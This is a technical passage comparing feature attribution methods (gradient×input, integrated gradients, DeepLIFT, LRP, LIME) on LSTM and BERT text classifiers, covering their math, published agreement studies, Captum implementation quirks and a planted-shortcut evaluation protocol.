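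ε-LRP and DeepLIFT coincide under three conditions: the baseline is zero, the network has no biases, and $g(0) = 0$. Every unit then has the value 0 in the baseline run, and the Rescale multiplier reduces to $g(z)/z$. If the nonlinearities are also all ReLUs, gradient×input gives the same scores too. So does integrated gradients, because multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies every value inside it by the same number. No ReLU switches on or off along the path, and the gradient stays constant. In a ReLU network with a zero baseline, then, biases are what allow these methods to differ. The ReLU version of the "not good" classifier had a bias of −1.

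In a linear model, where gradient×input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT already coincide, ε-LRP and occlusion give the same scores too.

### Testing scores on groups of words

Ancona and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on which map looked best. They define a property called Sensitivity-n. A method has it if, for every set $S$ of $n$ inputs, the scores in the set add up to the change in output when all of them are set to zero:

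$$\sum_{i \in S} s_i = f(x) - f(x_{S=0})$$

Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by construction. When $n$ is the total number of inputs, Sensitivity-$n$ is completeness with a zero baseline, which integrated gradients satisfies. No method satisfies Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly, so the paper measures how close each method comes.

For each input, the researchers drew 100 random sets of features of a given size. They computed the correlation between the sets' summed scores and the actual changes in output, then averaged it over about a thousand inputs. They repeated this for sizes from one feature to about 80% of the features. Correlation is a looser standard than the definition, since a method that doubled every correct score would still have a perfect correlation.

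Both IMDb networks used the 5,000 most frequent words, 32-dimensional embeddings and reviews of at most 500 words. The shallow network had one hidden layer of 250 ReLU units, which the other network replaced with a 64-unit LSTM. Each classified 87.3% of the test reviews correctly. A word's score was the sum of the attributions across its embedding dimensions, keeping their signs.

On the shallow network, all the methods gave equivalent results, and their correlations were at the maximum for almost every set size. Small biases could explain why the gradient-based methods agreed with one another, but not why the scores also predicted the effect of deleting large groups of words. Predicting that effect requires a nearly linear network, and Ancona and colleagues conclude that each word contributed to the output independently of its context. Such a network cannot reverse "good" after "not", yet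 it was as accurate as the LSTM. The agreement is weak evidence that the methods are reliable, because any reasonable method would do well on a model this simple.

DeepLIFT diverged from integrated gradients on the LSTM, which multiplies signals together. The two methods had correlated very closely in the networks without such multiplication, including several image networks. Ancona and colleagues advise against using their version of DeepLIFT on networks that multiply signals.

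### What goes wrong at a product

In their counterexample to DeepLIFT's completeness, $h(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, the three methods give different scores. With a zero baseline, the scores at (2, 2) should sum to $h(2, 2) = 1 \cdot 2 = 2$.

The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is the other factor, 2, and the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is 1. Gradient×input therefore gives 4 and 2, a total of 6. On the path of integrated gradients, both inputs equal $2\alpha$, and both derivatives are 0 until $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$, when the first ReLU switches on:

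$$s_1 = 2\int_{1/2}^{1} 2\alpha\, d\alpha = 1.5, \qquad s_2 = 2\int_{1/2}^{1} (2\alpha - 1)\, d\alpha = 0.5$$

DeepLIFT corrects for the threshold of the first ReLU by averaging its slope as the ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1, which gives a multiplier of ½. It doesn't correct for the multiplication, because the modified chain rule has no averaged slope for a product and keeps the ordinary derivatives, 2 and 1. The scores are $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 = 2$ and $2 \times 1 \times 1 = 2$, a total of 4.

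An LSTM multiplies signals at every word. It carries a memory $c_t$ from word to word and computes a state $h_t$ from it:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ is the new information from word $t$, and $\tanh$ is a nonlinear function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are sigmoids with values between 0 and 1 that control, respectively, how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the candidate to add and how much of the result to output. Since the gates and the candidate all depend on the current word and the previous state, a word can add information or change what happens to information from other words.

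In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues listed how to apply DeepLIFT to such networks as an open question. Their 2016 product rule would have kept the correct total, but Ancona and colleagues did not use it.

### Treating gates as weights

Arras, Montavon and colleagues had already proposed a different solution for LRP in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017). In their rule, the gate in each product receives no relevance and the other factor, the source, receives all of it. They argue that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, which leaves little relevance to pass to the source.

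Applying the rule to DeepLIFT in the counterexample restores the correct total of 2, but the split between $x_1$ and $x_2$ depends on which factor is treated as the gate. The scores are 2 and 0 if the gate is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, and 0 and 2 if it is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$. In an LSTM, the architecture determines the choice because the sigmoids are the gates.

The rule gives no credit to a word that acts only through the gate, so it can miss negation. Suppose "superb" supplies a source value of 2, and "hardly" only lowers the gate from 0.9 to 0.1. The logit then falls from 1.8 to 0.2. The rule assigns the whole 0.2 to "superb" and 0 to "hardly", although deleting "hardly" would raise the logit by 1.6.

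Trained LSTMs seem to send at least part of a negation through the candidate as well. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) applied LRP with the gate rule to an LSTM trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They averaged the scores for 213 two-word phrases in which a negation turned a positive word negative, as in "not good". The negation scored 2.5 towards the negative class and the positive word −1.4. "Good" thus counted as positive and "not" as what reversed it. None of the five methods divided the scores this way in the two-word classifier.

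The same paper tests how much the product rule matters. The researchers trained 50 tiny LSTMs to read a sequence of numbers and add the two that arrived through a separate input dimension. The correct score for each is the number itself. With the gate rule, the LRP scores correlated almost perfectly with both numbers. With a rule that split relevance equally between gate and source, the correlations were only 0.29 and 0.51. Gradient×input also did almost perfectly, so the toy task does not show that LRP is better.

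In a deletion test on film-review sentences, the researchers removed up to three of the highest-scoring words from each correctly classified sentence and measured the loss of accuracy, on a scale where random deletion scores 0 and occlusion scores 100. LRP scored 97 with the gate rule and −3 with the equal split, while gradient×input scored 66. Three of the four researchers had also proposed the gate rule, but the gap between the two LRP versions is large, and they differ only in how they treat products.

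### Documents made of mixed sentences

In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) judged DeepLIFT much more favourably than Ancona and colleagues did. They shuffled the sentences of test documents, joined them ten at a time and had a network classify each mixture. If the network labelled a mixture positive, a method scored a hit when its top word came from a positive review, so no person had to judge which words looked relevant.

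The experiments used reviews from Yelp, a site that covers restaurants and other businesses, and posts from 20 internet newsgroups, which the network had to sort by topic. The table gives the share of hits for an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which detects short runs of words and has no gates. The gradient-based scores are signed sums computed from the raw class score.

| Method | Yelp, LSTM | Yelp, CNN | Newsgroups, LSTM | Newsgroups, CNN |
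|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| ε-LRP | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Random word | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

Poerner and colleagues recommend LRP, DeepLIFT and a version of LIME that samples short stretches of text. In the CNN, which uses ReLU nonlinearities, the four methods in the table perform almost identically. We would expect this of ε-LRP and gradient×input from the modified chain rule. In the LSTM, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT perform much better than the other two.

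This does not contradict Ancona and colleagues, because the two groups tested different versions of DeepLIFT. Ancona and colleagues used the ordinary derivative at products. Poerner and colleagues used the gate rule, which treats each gate as a fixed weight that receives no relevance of its own. They adopted it because LRP and DeepLIFT had performed relatively poorly on a sentiment LSTM in an earlier experiment by the same group. Arras and colleagues make the same diagnosis in their 2019 paper and call the earlier results for recurrent networks inconclusive.

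However, the gate rule does not fully restore completeness to DeepLIFT. The formulas in the supplement to the preprint *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) use the gate's value from the run on the text, even if it was different in the baseline run. Suppose the source rises from 0.5 to 1 while the gate rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Their product rises by 0.7, from 0.1 to 0.8, but the rule assigns only $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ to the source and nothing to the gate, which leaves 0.3 unassigned. The attributions add up to the full change if the source is 0 at the baseline or the gate does not change.

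The hybrid-document test cannot detect this loss, because it checks only where the top word came from. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness but still found fewer correct words in the LSTM. Poerner and colleagues used 50 steps and suspect that the LSTM may need more. The test is also rough, because a positive review can contain a negative sentence and a random word on Yelp scores a hit about 70% of the time. They therefore trust the comparisons between methods more than the absolute figures.

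### Different baselines or different methods

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, attribute most of the disagreement to baselines. They trained networks on artificial tables of numbers, where they knew how much each variable contributed to the outcome. In one example the outcome was $X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise, and $X_2$ had an average of 2. Methods with a zero baseline gave $X_2$ an average score of about 2. When the baseline was the average of each variable, the scores for $X_2$ centred on 0.

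Such a shift can change which input ranks first. Suppose $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 2.5$, where $X_1$ has an average of 0, as in the study, and $X_2$ has an average of 2. The scores are 1 and 2.5 when measured against zero, but 1 and 0.5 when measured against the averages.

Koenen and Wright then correlated each variable's scores with its true effects across 1,000 test cases, which removes differences in shift and scale. With centred data, gradient×input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley-based methods mostly agreed, although gradient×input did worse when the effects were nonlinear. Koenen and Wright conclude that the methods disagree mainly because they use different baselines. But the simulated variables all acted independently of one another, and the networks had no gates or other products. The tests therefore lacked joint effects like that of "not good", which made the methods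 disagree in the two-word classifier even when the baseline was the same.

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on real reviews. They computed both with Captum and used padding tokens, which fill up short texts, as the baseline. They compared the two methods' rankings of all the words in a text by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. In an LSTM that reads in both directions, τ averaged 0.73 on IMDb and 0.87 on SST-2. Ignoring ties, the methods put about 87% and 93% of word pairs in the same order, so gates do not always make the two methods disagree widely. In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, τ was 0.14 on IMDb and 0.05 on SST-2. The methods agreed on the order of only 57% and 52% of pairs, little better than chance. Because both methods used the same baseline, the choice of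 baseline cannot explain this disagreement.

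## BERT on 100 film reviews: how far the maps overlap and why

Neely and colleagues left gradient×input out of their comparison, so the low agreement they found on DistilBERT concerns only two of the three methods. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) compared all three on BERT in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*. They added a linear layer to BERT-base, trained the classifier on IMDb and drew 100 reviews, half positive, with a limit of 256 tokens each. They ran seven attribution methods with Captum's default settings. To motivate an experiment with human readers, they counted how many of the 40 highest-scoring words each pair of methods shared. The table gives the average overlap in percent for five of the methods.

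| | Plain gradient | Gradient×input | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 100 | 37.7 | 40.3 | 37.9 | 28.8 |
| Gradient×input | 37.7 | 100 | 37.0 | 87.2 | 28.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.3 | 37.0 | 100 | 37.5 | 29.7 |
| DeepLIFT | 37.9 | 87.2 | 37.5 | 100 | 28.3 |
| LIME | 28.8 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 28.3 | 100 |

Gradient×input and DeepLIFT shared about 35 of their 40 words, and their rows are nearly the same throughout. Each shared only about 15 words with integrated gradients. Anyone who trusted words picked by two of the three methods would therefore mostly be relying on agreement between gradient×input and DeepLIFT, which produce nearly the same map.

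The other two methods ranked words by BERT's attention weights, which set how much each token draws on every other token. The average of these weights over all layers shared 57.5% of its top words with the plain gradient, but only 31% to 35% with gradient×input, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients.

### How much overlap chance would give

Two maps that each picked 40 words at random would also share some. In a review of $n$ words, each word in the first map has a probability of $40/n$ of being in the second, so the expected overlap is $40/n$. An overlap of 37.0% is 14.8 words, which can be compared with the number that chance would give:

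| Words in the review | Overlap by chance | Shared words by chance | Shared words beyond chance, at 37.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 66.7% | 26.7 | −11.9 |
| 100 | 40.0% | 16.0 | −1.2 |
| 140 | 28.6% | 11.4 | 3.4 |
| 200 | 20.0% | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| 256 | 15.6% | 6.3 | 8.6 |

Lu and colleagues don't report the lengths of their reviews. The average length alone would not be enough to calculate the overlap expected by chance, because short reviews raise it more than long ones lower it. If half the reviews had 100 words and half had 256, the average overlap expected by chance would be 27.8%, compared with 22.5% for a review of the average length, 178 words.

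LIME provides a rough check on the chance level. Its overlap with each of the other six methods was between 28.3% and 29.7%, although those methods differ a great deal among themselves. Such similar figures suggest that LIME's top words had little to do with any of the other maps and that the chance level was not far below 28%, or somewhat lower if LIME did agree slightly with the others.

To correct for chance, we can divide the gain over chance by the largest possible gain. With a chance level of 28.3%, the corrected agreement between gradient×input and integrated gradients is $(37.0 - 28.3)/(100 - 28.3)$, or 12%. With a chance level of 20%, it is 21%. Random maps would probably share 8 to 11 words, compared with the 15 that these two methods shared. The correction hardly changes the agreement between gradient×input and DeepLIFT, which stays at 82% to 84%.

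### Other measures of agreement

Other studies measure agreement differently, and their figures can't be compared directly with those of Lu and colleagues. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked data scientists what they would call a disagreement and turned the answers into six measures:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two maps have in common. The overlap table uses this measure with $k = 40$.
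- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both rankings.
- Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if its score has the same sign in both maps.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.
- Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient between the two rankings of a chosen set of features.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs in that set that both maps put in the same order.

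For their text experiment, Krishna and colleagues trained an LSTM to sort sentences from the AG News collection of news articles into four topics. They set $k$ to 11, about a quarter of the average text length, so chance would give a feature agreement of about 0.25. Gradient×input and the plain gradient reached 0.61, and the gradient-based methods generally agreed better with one another than with the other methods. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs, but chance would give only about 0.02, because two random rankings of 44 words put the same word in a given position once in 44 tries.

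Chance matters even more when there are few features. Krishna and colleagues treat a feature agreement below 0.75 as a non-trivial disagreement. One of their datasets describes criminal defendants by seven features, and for $k = 5$ two random rankings of these features have an agreement of 0.71 on average. On this dataset, gradient×input and integrated gradients agreed strongly by every measure, unlike on BERT. Krishna and colleagues didn't test DeepLIFT.

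Neely and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which needs no correction for chance because unrelated rankings score 0 however long the text is. But τ gives the order of two unimportant words as much weight as the order of the two most important ones. In their maps for the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", almost all the methods highlighted "technically". The maps look roughly alike, yet the average τ was 0.01.

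Agreement between closely related methods gives a sense of how high τ could go. Neely and colleagues also tested Grad-SHAP, which builds on integrated gradients. Its τ with integrated gradients was 0.94 on IMDb and 0.97 on SST-2 in the LSTM, but only 0.55 and 0.50 in DistilBERT, where the two methods ranked about a quarter of all word pairs in opposite orders.

A method's settings can matter as much as the choice of method. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, used 250 masked copies per text for LIME, and the 2022 version used 1,000. Between the two versions, the τ between LIME and integrated gradients in the LSTM rose from 0.25 to 0.65 on IMDb. Sampling noise may therefore explain much of LIME's disagreement with other methods on long reviews, but probably not all of it, because the same figure fell from 0.62 to 0.50 on SST-2.

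Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, define a measure called agreement@k for any number of methods. Each token gets a relevance, the share of methods that put it in their top $k$. The measure is the average relevance of all tokens that at least one method selected. Suppose two methods share a fraction $o$ of their top $k$ tokens. Together they select $2k - ok$ different tokens, whose relevances add up to $k$, so

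$$\text{agreement@}k = \frac{k}{2k - ok} = \frac{1}{2 - o}$$

Two maps with no words in common still score 0.5 on this scale. The 37.0% overlap between gradient×input and integrated gradients becomes 0.61, LIME's 28.3% becomes 0.58, and the 87.2% becomes 0.89. A reader who didn't know the formula could easily mistake 0.61 for moderate agreement.

Kamp and colleagues applied the measure to a DistilBERT model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The pairs of methods that included integrated gradients or gradient×input agreed least. The fixed $k$ was part of the problem, because it may separate two tokens with nearly equal scores. They instead selected every token that scored above the sentence's average and higher than both its neighbours. This raised those two methods' agreement with the others by only 0.01 to 0.02 over a fixed $k$ of 4, the average number of words people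 had marked. The choice of cutoff therefore seems to explain only a small part of the disagreement.

All these measures compare maps with each other, not with the model. Neely and colleagues point out that when agreement is low, at most one of the disagreeing methods can be right if there is one correct ranking of the words. But they also note that a ranking may capture only a small part of the model's behaviour, in which case several different rankings could be equally faithful. High agreement doesn't prove faithfulness either, and the agreement between gradient×input and DeepLIFT has a mundane explanation.

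### Which operations get DeepLIFT's rule

Lu and colleagues don't explain the 87.2%. According to Captum's *DeepLift* page, DeepLIFT uses a baseline of zeros unless the user supplies another. With that baseline, it multiplies each embedding number by its combined multiplier, while gradient×input multiplies the same number by its derivative. The two maps can therefore differ only if DeepLIFT uses an average slope instead of the ordinary derivative for some operation in the network.

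In Captum, this depends on how the programmer wrote the network. In PyTorch, the software in which most such models run, a programmer can apply a nonlinearity by creating it as a module, a named component of the network, or by calling it as a function in the middle of a calculation. Both give the same output. But Captum's DeepLIFT traditionally worked by attaching extra code to modules, which isn't possible with a function call. Captum's *FAQ* warns that DeepLIFT "will not work appropriately with functional non-linearities". The program uses the ordinary gradient for that operation instead of stopping with an error.

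BERT has several kinds of operation that DeepLIFT would have to treat specially. Each of its 12 layers contains products of signals and a softmax, which turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1. Each layer also has a GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and two layer normalizations, which rescale the numbers that represent a token. Lu and colleagues used the BERT implementation from Hugging Face's model library. In 2020, a user who examined that implementation reported that neither the softmax nor the hidden activations were implemented as modules. If this was still true in 2024, DeepLIFT used the ordinary gradient for nearly all of BERT, as gradient×input does.

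DeepLIFT and gradient×input can't have done the same calculation everywhere, because their maps would then have been identical. Hugging Face's BERT has a tanh module in its pooler, an optional layer just before the classifier, and using an average slope there would change the scores somewhat. I infer this from the code, as Lu and colleagues don't say whether their classifier used the pooler, but it would explain why the overlap was so high yet incomplete. If so, the 87.2% overlap mostly reflects how Captum implements DeepLIFT and is weak evidence about whether the two methods agree in principle.

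The same caution applies to LSTMs. According to Captum's documentation, the library can't access the tanh and sigmoid functions inside PyTorch's built-in LSTM. If Neely and colleagues used the built-in version, their high LSTM correlations are between integrated gradients and something close to an ordinary gradient multiplied by the difference from the baseline.

Captum has since changed. The release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum* mention no new DeepLIFT rules for version 0.7.0, the current one when the study by Lu and colleagues appeared, or for its successor 0.8.0. But by June 2026 the source code of Captum also intercepted many function calls:

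| Operation | Module rules only | Source code of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh module | Average slope | Average slope |
| GELU as a function call | Ordinary gradient | Average slope |
| Softmax as a function call | Ordinary gradient | Special rules for each step |
| Product of two signals | Ordinary gradient | Joint effect split equally |
| Built-in layer normalization | Ordinary gradient | Ordinary gradient |
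| Fused attention (one call for the whole operation) | Ordinary gradient | Ordinary gradient |

For "not good" in the product network, the new rule changes DeepLIFT's scores from −1 and −2 to 0 and −1, which match the integrated gradients scores. An analyst who updates Captum may therefore get a different DeepLIFT map for the same model.

### A softmax that broke the sum

Giving an operation its DeepLIFT rule does not always improve the map. Lightrun's *Large DeepLift delta with BERT explicit softmax init* reproduces a 2020 discussion among Captum's users and developers, in which a user had followed the advice to turn BERT's softmax into a module. Afterwards, the completeness error, which Captum calls the delta, went from −1.93 to −12,386,754 for the same inputs. This error is the amount by which the scores miss their required total.

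The discussion doesn't settle the cause, but a small example shows how such numbers can arise. Suppose a token has two attention scores that are both 0 in the baseline run, so that each gets a weight of 0.5. On the review the scores are 0.001 and 2. The first weight falls to 0.119, because the other score has grown, while its own score has barely moved. The average slope for the first score is

$$\frac{0.119 - 0.5}{0.001 - 0} \approx -381$$

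although the ordinary derivative is only 0.105. Captum falls back on the ordinary derivative when the inputs differ by less than $10^{-10}$, and 0.001 is far above that. Multiplying −381 by the true change of 0.001 gives the right answer, −0.38. But the layers below still used ordinary gradients for their products and normalizations. If those put the change at 0.5 instead of 0.001, the contribution becomes −190, and with 12 layers such errors can multiply.

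A Captum developer found that the scores in a small test network added up only when the softmax got the same plain rule as other nonlinearities. After a change to how the softmax rule normalized its result, the user reported a delta of −8.5, compared with 1,294,020 before, and a ranking similar to integrated gradients'. The post mentions both a one-layer and a 12-layer model, so some of the improvement may come from using a smaller network. An error of 8.5 is still large for a logit, since a logit of 5 already gives a probability close to 1.

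The original delta of −1.93 was much smaller, but the user found the maps misleading both before and after the change. A large completeness error shows that something is wrong with the calculation, but individual words can still get the wrong share when the error is small.

tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial for a library that analyses models of DNA, has a cleaner case. It applies a DeepLIFT variant to a network whose last step multiplies each output by its softmax. The library's list of nonlinear operations didn't include that step, and the completeness errors for 20 baselines ranged from 0.66 to 1.40. After the tutorial's author added the step to the list, they fell to about one ten-millionth. The library issues a warning whenever the error is too high. Captum returns its delta only on request.

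### Attention and layer normalization

DeepLIFT and gradient×input produce nearly identical maps, but this does not explain why both differ so much from integrated gradients. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) trace the failure of gradient×input in transformers to attention and layer normalization. Passing the scores backward through either one changes their total.

Attention computes a token's new representation as a weighted average $y = \sum_i p_i v_i$. The values $v_i$ come from the tokens' embeddings, and the weights $p_i$ are the softmax of the attention scores $a_i$, each of which is a product of two quantities that also come from embeddings. If we multiply all the embeddings by α and ignore biases, the values grow by a factor of α and the attention scores by α². The sum of the gradient×input scores is the rate at which the output changes with α at $\alpha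 = 1$:

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = y + 2 \sum_i p_i\, (a_i - \bar a)\, v_i, \qquad \bar a = \sum_i p_i a_i$$

The second term is twice the covariance between the attention scores and the values. Suppose two tokens have attention scores of 1.10 and 0, which give weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and values of 1 and 0. The output is 0.75, and it would be 0 if the embeddings were zero. The gradient×input scores add up to 1.16 instead of 0.75 because the method extrapolates the current rate of change in attention all the way to zero embeddings. The scores for "not good" overshot in the same way, because two factors both depended on the input.

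Layer normalization does the opposite and removes nearly the whole sum. For each token, it subtracts the average $\mu_i$ of the token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation:

$$y_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij} - \mu_i}{\sqrt{v_i + \epsilon}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the variance of the token's numbers, and ε is a tiny constant ($10^{-12}$ in BERT) that prevents division by zero. (BERT then multiplies and shifts the results by learned amounts, which doesn't affect the argument.) The formula of Ali and colleagues relates the scores before the normalization to those after it:

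$$\sum_j x_{ij} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \left(1 - \frac{v_i}{v_i + \epsilon}\right) \sum_j y_{ij} \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_{ij}}$$

With a variance of 0.01, the factor in brackets is about $10^{-10}$, so the signed sum is almost zero. BERT has 25 layer normalizations, one after the embeddings and two in each layer. The sum of its gradient×input scores is therefore largely unrelated to the logit.

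### Why two methods could give the same ranking

The very first normalization has a curious consequence. BERT adds three embeddings for each token, one for the word, one for its position and one for the segment of text it belongs to, and sends the sum straight into a layer normalization. Suppose an analyst treats these sums as the input $x$. If a token's numbers are 3 and 1, the normalization turns them into 1 and −1. If we double them to 6 and 2, it still produces 1 and −1. Leaving aside the small constant ε, we can multiply every token's embedding by any positive α without changing the output:

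$$f(\alpha x) = f(x)$$

The same is true if we scale the embedding of only one token. Its signed gradient×input score is the rate at which the output changes with that token's scale, so every word in every review scores zero, whatever the classifier has learned. In practice, a computer will return tiny numbers instead of exact zeros because of ε and rounding, and plotting software that stretches the colours to the largest score can turn these numbers into a normal-looking map.

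Now consider integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros. Differentiating both sides of $f(\alpha x) = f(x)$ with respect to $x_{ij}$ shows how the gradient changes along the path:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}(x)$$

Halfway to the baseline, the gradient is twice as large but points in the same direction. With $m$ evenly spaced steps at $\alpha = 1/m, 2/m, \dots, 1$, the score of each embedding number is

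$$x_{ij}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{m}{k}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}(x) = \left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1m\right) x_{ij}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}(x)$$

The factor in brackets is 5.19 for 100 steps and is the same for every number in every token's embedding. Integrated gradients therefore returns gradient×input multiplied by 5.19, so both methods rank the tokens in the same order. The Gauss–Legendre rule, which spaces the points unevenly, changes only the factor, which is about 9.0 for 50 points.

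The signed sums are zero for both methods, but the norms are not, because opposite signs don't cancel in a norm. The normalization alone forces the two methods to agree, so their agreement isn't evidence that a map of norms is informative, even though it would look that way. Such cancellation might also partly explain why Zaman and Belinkov found almost no correlation between languages for gradient×input with the mean but a strong one with the L2 norm.

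A completeness check exposes the problem. When the embeddings are zero, the normalization returns zeros, so the baseline's logit generally differs from the review's. If the difference is 3, the scores should sum to 3, but the computed scores sum to about 0. The logit changes where the standard deviation of the scaled embedding is about as small as $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, which is around $\alpha = 10^{-5}$ for an embedding with a variance of 0.01. The first of 100 evenly spaced steps is at $\alpha = 0.01$, a thousand times further from the baseline, so all the steps miss the change, and 1,000 evenly spaced steps would miss it too.

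The argument does not apply if the analyst computes the scores after the first normalization, because the later layers respond to the scale of their input. Captum's FAQ suggests computing attributions at the output of the embedding layer, which in Hugging Face's BERT comes after the normalization. The argument also does not apply with a baseline of padding or mask tokens, because the path between the baseline and the input changes the direction of the embeddings as well as their size.

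It also fails if only the word embeddings shrink to zero and the position and segment embeddings stay fixed, because the word's share of the mixture then changes along the path, and so does the output. The normalization still forces the signed gradient×input scores of the three embeddings to sum to zero for each token. If the word embedding scores 0.4, the position and segment embeddings together score −0.4, which a map of the word scores leaves out.

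Lu and colleagues don't say where in the network they measured the scores or how they combined the numbers within an embedding. Their table rules out scaling the summed embeddings before the first normalization and ranking the words by norm, because gradient×input and integrated gradients would then have shared all 40 words instead of 15. If they had used signed sums there, they would have been ranking little more than numerical residue. Scores from after the normalization, or from the word embeddings alone, would be informative but could differ between the two methods, because attention and the remaining normalizations change along the path from zero. The 37.0% may therefore reflect how differently the methods treat these operations, but the table alone isn't enough to establish this.

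### Rules that keep the sum

Ali and colleagues fix gradient×input by treating the attention weights $p_i$ and the divisor $\sqrt{v_i + \epsilon}$ as constants in the backward pass. Attention then becomes a fixed weighted average and layer normalization becomes a fixed linear step, so both preserve the sum of the scores. In the attention example, the scores add up to 0.75, as they should. The method is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and needs only a small code change, since standard software can exclude a quantity from the gradient.

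Holding the attention weights constant has the same weakness as the gate rule for LSTMs, which gave no credit to "hardly" when the word acted only by closing a gate. In a transformer, a word may matter because it draws attention towards "superb" or away from it, but it gets no credit for that influence if the weights are treated as fixed.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) therefore passes relevance through the softmax as well, and divides the relevance of a product equally between its factors. This credits words for their effect on the attention weights, but it makes the scores depend on how the network groups its multiplications. If a network computes $xyz$ as $(xy)z$, the equal split gives half of the relevance to $z$ and a quarter each to $x$ and $y$. If it computes $x(yz)$, $x$ gets half instead. The method therefore violates implementation invariance, as DeepLIFT did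 in the two small networks with identical outputs.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection and also compares both kinds of rule with occlusion on SST and IMDb. Scores that bypassed the softmax, as in the method of Ali and colleagues, matched the effect of leaving words out better than scores that passed through it, especially in the middle and later layers. In the deletion test on LSTMs by Arras and colleagues, the gate rule likewise did far better than the equal split. But occlusion is a debatable standard for repetitive reviews, because it gives two interchangeable words of praise a score of zero each. A method that divided the credit between them would therefore score worse in this comparison.

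## The word "eastwood" and a test with planted shortcuts

In one sentence from SST-2, common attribution methods give the word "eastwood" very different scores for the same BERT classifier. In the opening example of their paper, Bastings and colleagues report that the L2 norm of the gradient ranks the word highest in the sentence, gradient×input ranks it lowest, and integrated gradients puts it in the middle. LIME's score for "eastwood" is the highest in one version of the paper but middling in their December 2022 blog post announcing the work. LIME masks words at random, and its scores also depend on the token that replaces them, so two runs can produce different maps.

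Suppose a developer suspects that the classifier has learned to associate the names of actors and directors with praise or criticism. The gradient norm seems to confirm this, while integrated gradients suggests that the name hardly matters. Gradient×input gives the name its lowest score, which is harder to interpret. According to PAIR's *Components and Features*, the documentation for the Google tool that drew the maps, a negative gradient×input score suggests that the prediction would be stronger without the word. The name could therefore matter a great deal and count against the predicted class. The gradient norm has no sign, so it can't show whether this is the case.

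The developer can't tell whether the sentence supports the suspicion, and more sentences like it would not help, because nobody knows how much the classifier relies on names in any of them.

### Planting a cue

Bastings and colleagues therefore trained classifiers whose most important words they knew in advance. Their protocol has six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut and invent tokens for it that don't occur in the data.
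2. Copy randomly chosen texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and set each copy's label by the rule of the shortcut, whatever the text says. Mix these copies with the original training data, and make a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
3. Train one model on the mixture and another of the same architecture on the original data alone. The two should do about equally well on the original test set.
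4. Run both models on the test set full of shortcuts. The model that saw the shortcut in training should get nearly everything right, and the other should do no better than chance.
5. Score and rank the words of these test texts with each attribution method.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted tokens.

In the blog post's example, the tokens are "zeroa" and "onea", and when both appear, whichever comes first decides the label. "A charming and zeroa fun onea movie" is labeled negative because "zeroa" comes first. With "zeroa" alone, the sentence keeps its original positive label.

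The fourth step shows that the model uses the planted tokens. The labels in the synthetic test set are unrelated to the rest of the text, so a model that ignored the tokens would be right only half the time. The models trained on the mixtures labelled at least 99.7% of the synthetic texts correctly in every experiment.

High accuracy alone doesn't prove that the planted tokens matter more than every other word. In about half of the test texts, the review's own words favour the same class as the tokens and could also contribute to the prediction. Bastings and colleagues therefore also ran a version in which the tokens always contradicted the original label and so had to outweigh the rest of the text. The results were very similar.

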